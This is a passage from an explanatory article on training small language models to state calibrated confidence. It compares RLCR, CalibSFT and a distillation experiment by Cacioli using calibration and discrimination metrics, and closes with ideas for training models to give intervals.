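Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, some with the necessary paragraphs removed. They then tested it on more HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets, including ones on trivia, science and mathematics.

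| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.21, only modestly better than the 0.235 that a model with the same accuracy would score by stating 62.1% every time. On the other datasets, its ECE of 0.21 was still large, though less than half the error after training on correctness alone.

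### Models that rarely state low confidence

A model can learn only from replies it actually produces. Wang and colleagues, whose September 2026 study found that small reasoning models start with a few high confidence values, show why this slows training. The push that training gives to each confidence value is proportional to

how often the model states it × (its reward − the average reward)

If the right confidence for a question is 30% but the model states 30% only once in a thousand replies, training hardly strengthens that response, however well it scores. Training therefore mostly shifts the model between values it already uses often. During training with RLCR and two similar methods, the ECE of Qwen3-8B fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, while its AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

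The same study reports better results on benchmarks, where RLCR raised the average AUROC over eight sets of mathematics problems from 0.719 to 0.824. One possible reason is that training used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Benchmarks also include very easy and very hard questions, where errors are easier to predict.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins:

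1. The model answers each of about 37,000 mathematics problems 50 times.
2. Each reply gets a new confidence, halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the reply's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the success rate is 40%, right replies get 70% and wrong ones 20%. The average is still 40%.
3. The researchers select the same number of replies for each confidence value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
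4. The model trains on the confidence in all the selected replies, but on the reasoning and answer only in the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

The table gives averages over eight mathematics sets and eight general ones, none of which the model had trained on directly.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, general | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
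|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT improved the average ECE and AUROC of all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, but it isn't a good substitute for them. On its own, it made discrimination worse on general questions. On GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time, it made the model far too cautious, which raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.31. Adding RLCR brought the ECE back to 0.03. CalibSFT also takes a lot of computation to prepare, since the first step alone produces more than 1.8 million replies.

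### A failed experiment and its repair

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence that reflected how often it was right across ten sampled answers. The model had been stating near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions. For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli drew ten answers and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This method requires knowing the right answers, so it isn't self-consistency in the usual sense, despite the study's title.

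The preregistered plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. The experiment failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model could do well in training by always outputting 95%.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained the model again. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled targets scored 0.501. Cacioli had not preregistered this fix, and the result comes from one run of one small model.

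The repaired model's confidence is useful for sorting answers but still badly calibrated. The model almost always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%. Its answers at 5% were right 22% of the time and those at 95% were right 77% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was 49.7%, about as low as in the failed version, so training on wrong answers probably wasn't the main cause of the drop. Like CalibSFT, the experiment suggests a model needs many examples of low confidence to learn when to state it.

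Another option is steering, which adjusts the model's activations without changing its weights, as Miao and Ungar did. But someone who can read the activations could report the internal estimate directly. In Cacioli's study, a simple probe of the untrained model's activations had an AUROC of 0.805, better than the repaired model's stated confidence. Steering or training makes more sense when the confidence has to appear in the model's own text.

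### From exact answers to intervals

Confidence training on one kind of question can help on another. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained two small models to state their success rates on GSM8K, where the answers are exact numbers. They then tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions not used in the training. Llama 3.2 3B's AUROC rose from 0.539 to 0.726 and its ECE fell from 0.225 to 0.065. Qwen2.5 1.5B improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.541 to 0.616 and ECE falling from 0.166 to 0.111.

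This shows transfer from questions with exact numerical answers to questions with answer choices, but in both tasks the model estimates the probability that an answer is right. To give an interval, it must estimate how wide a range has to be to contain the true value with a given probability, and none of these training studies tested that. A model could learn that it is right 40% of the time on a certain kind of problem without learning whether its wrong answers are off by 2% or by a factor of ten.

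A questioner may be able to avoid the problem by asking a trained model only for probabilities. For Iceland, the questioner could ask in separate requests how likely the area is to be below 90,000 square kilometres, below 95,000, and so on. The values at which the stated probability passes 5% and 95% would bound a 90% interval. This takes several requests per estimate, and the replies may contradict one another.

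Training directly on intervals also seems feasible. The log interval score is proper, and it would need no separate reward for correctness because only a model with a good estimate can safely give a narrow range. However, very large misses could dominate the training, and capping the penalty would make the score improper because the model could then ignore the most extreme outcomes.

A smaller first experiment would be to ask a model for 50% and 90% intervals on the same numerical questions before and after RLCR, then compare the intervals' coverage and scores. If the trained version's intervals were no better, that would suggest judging an answer and setting a range are separate skills, at least for that model.
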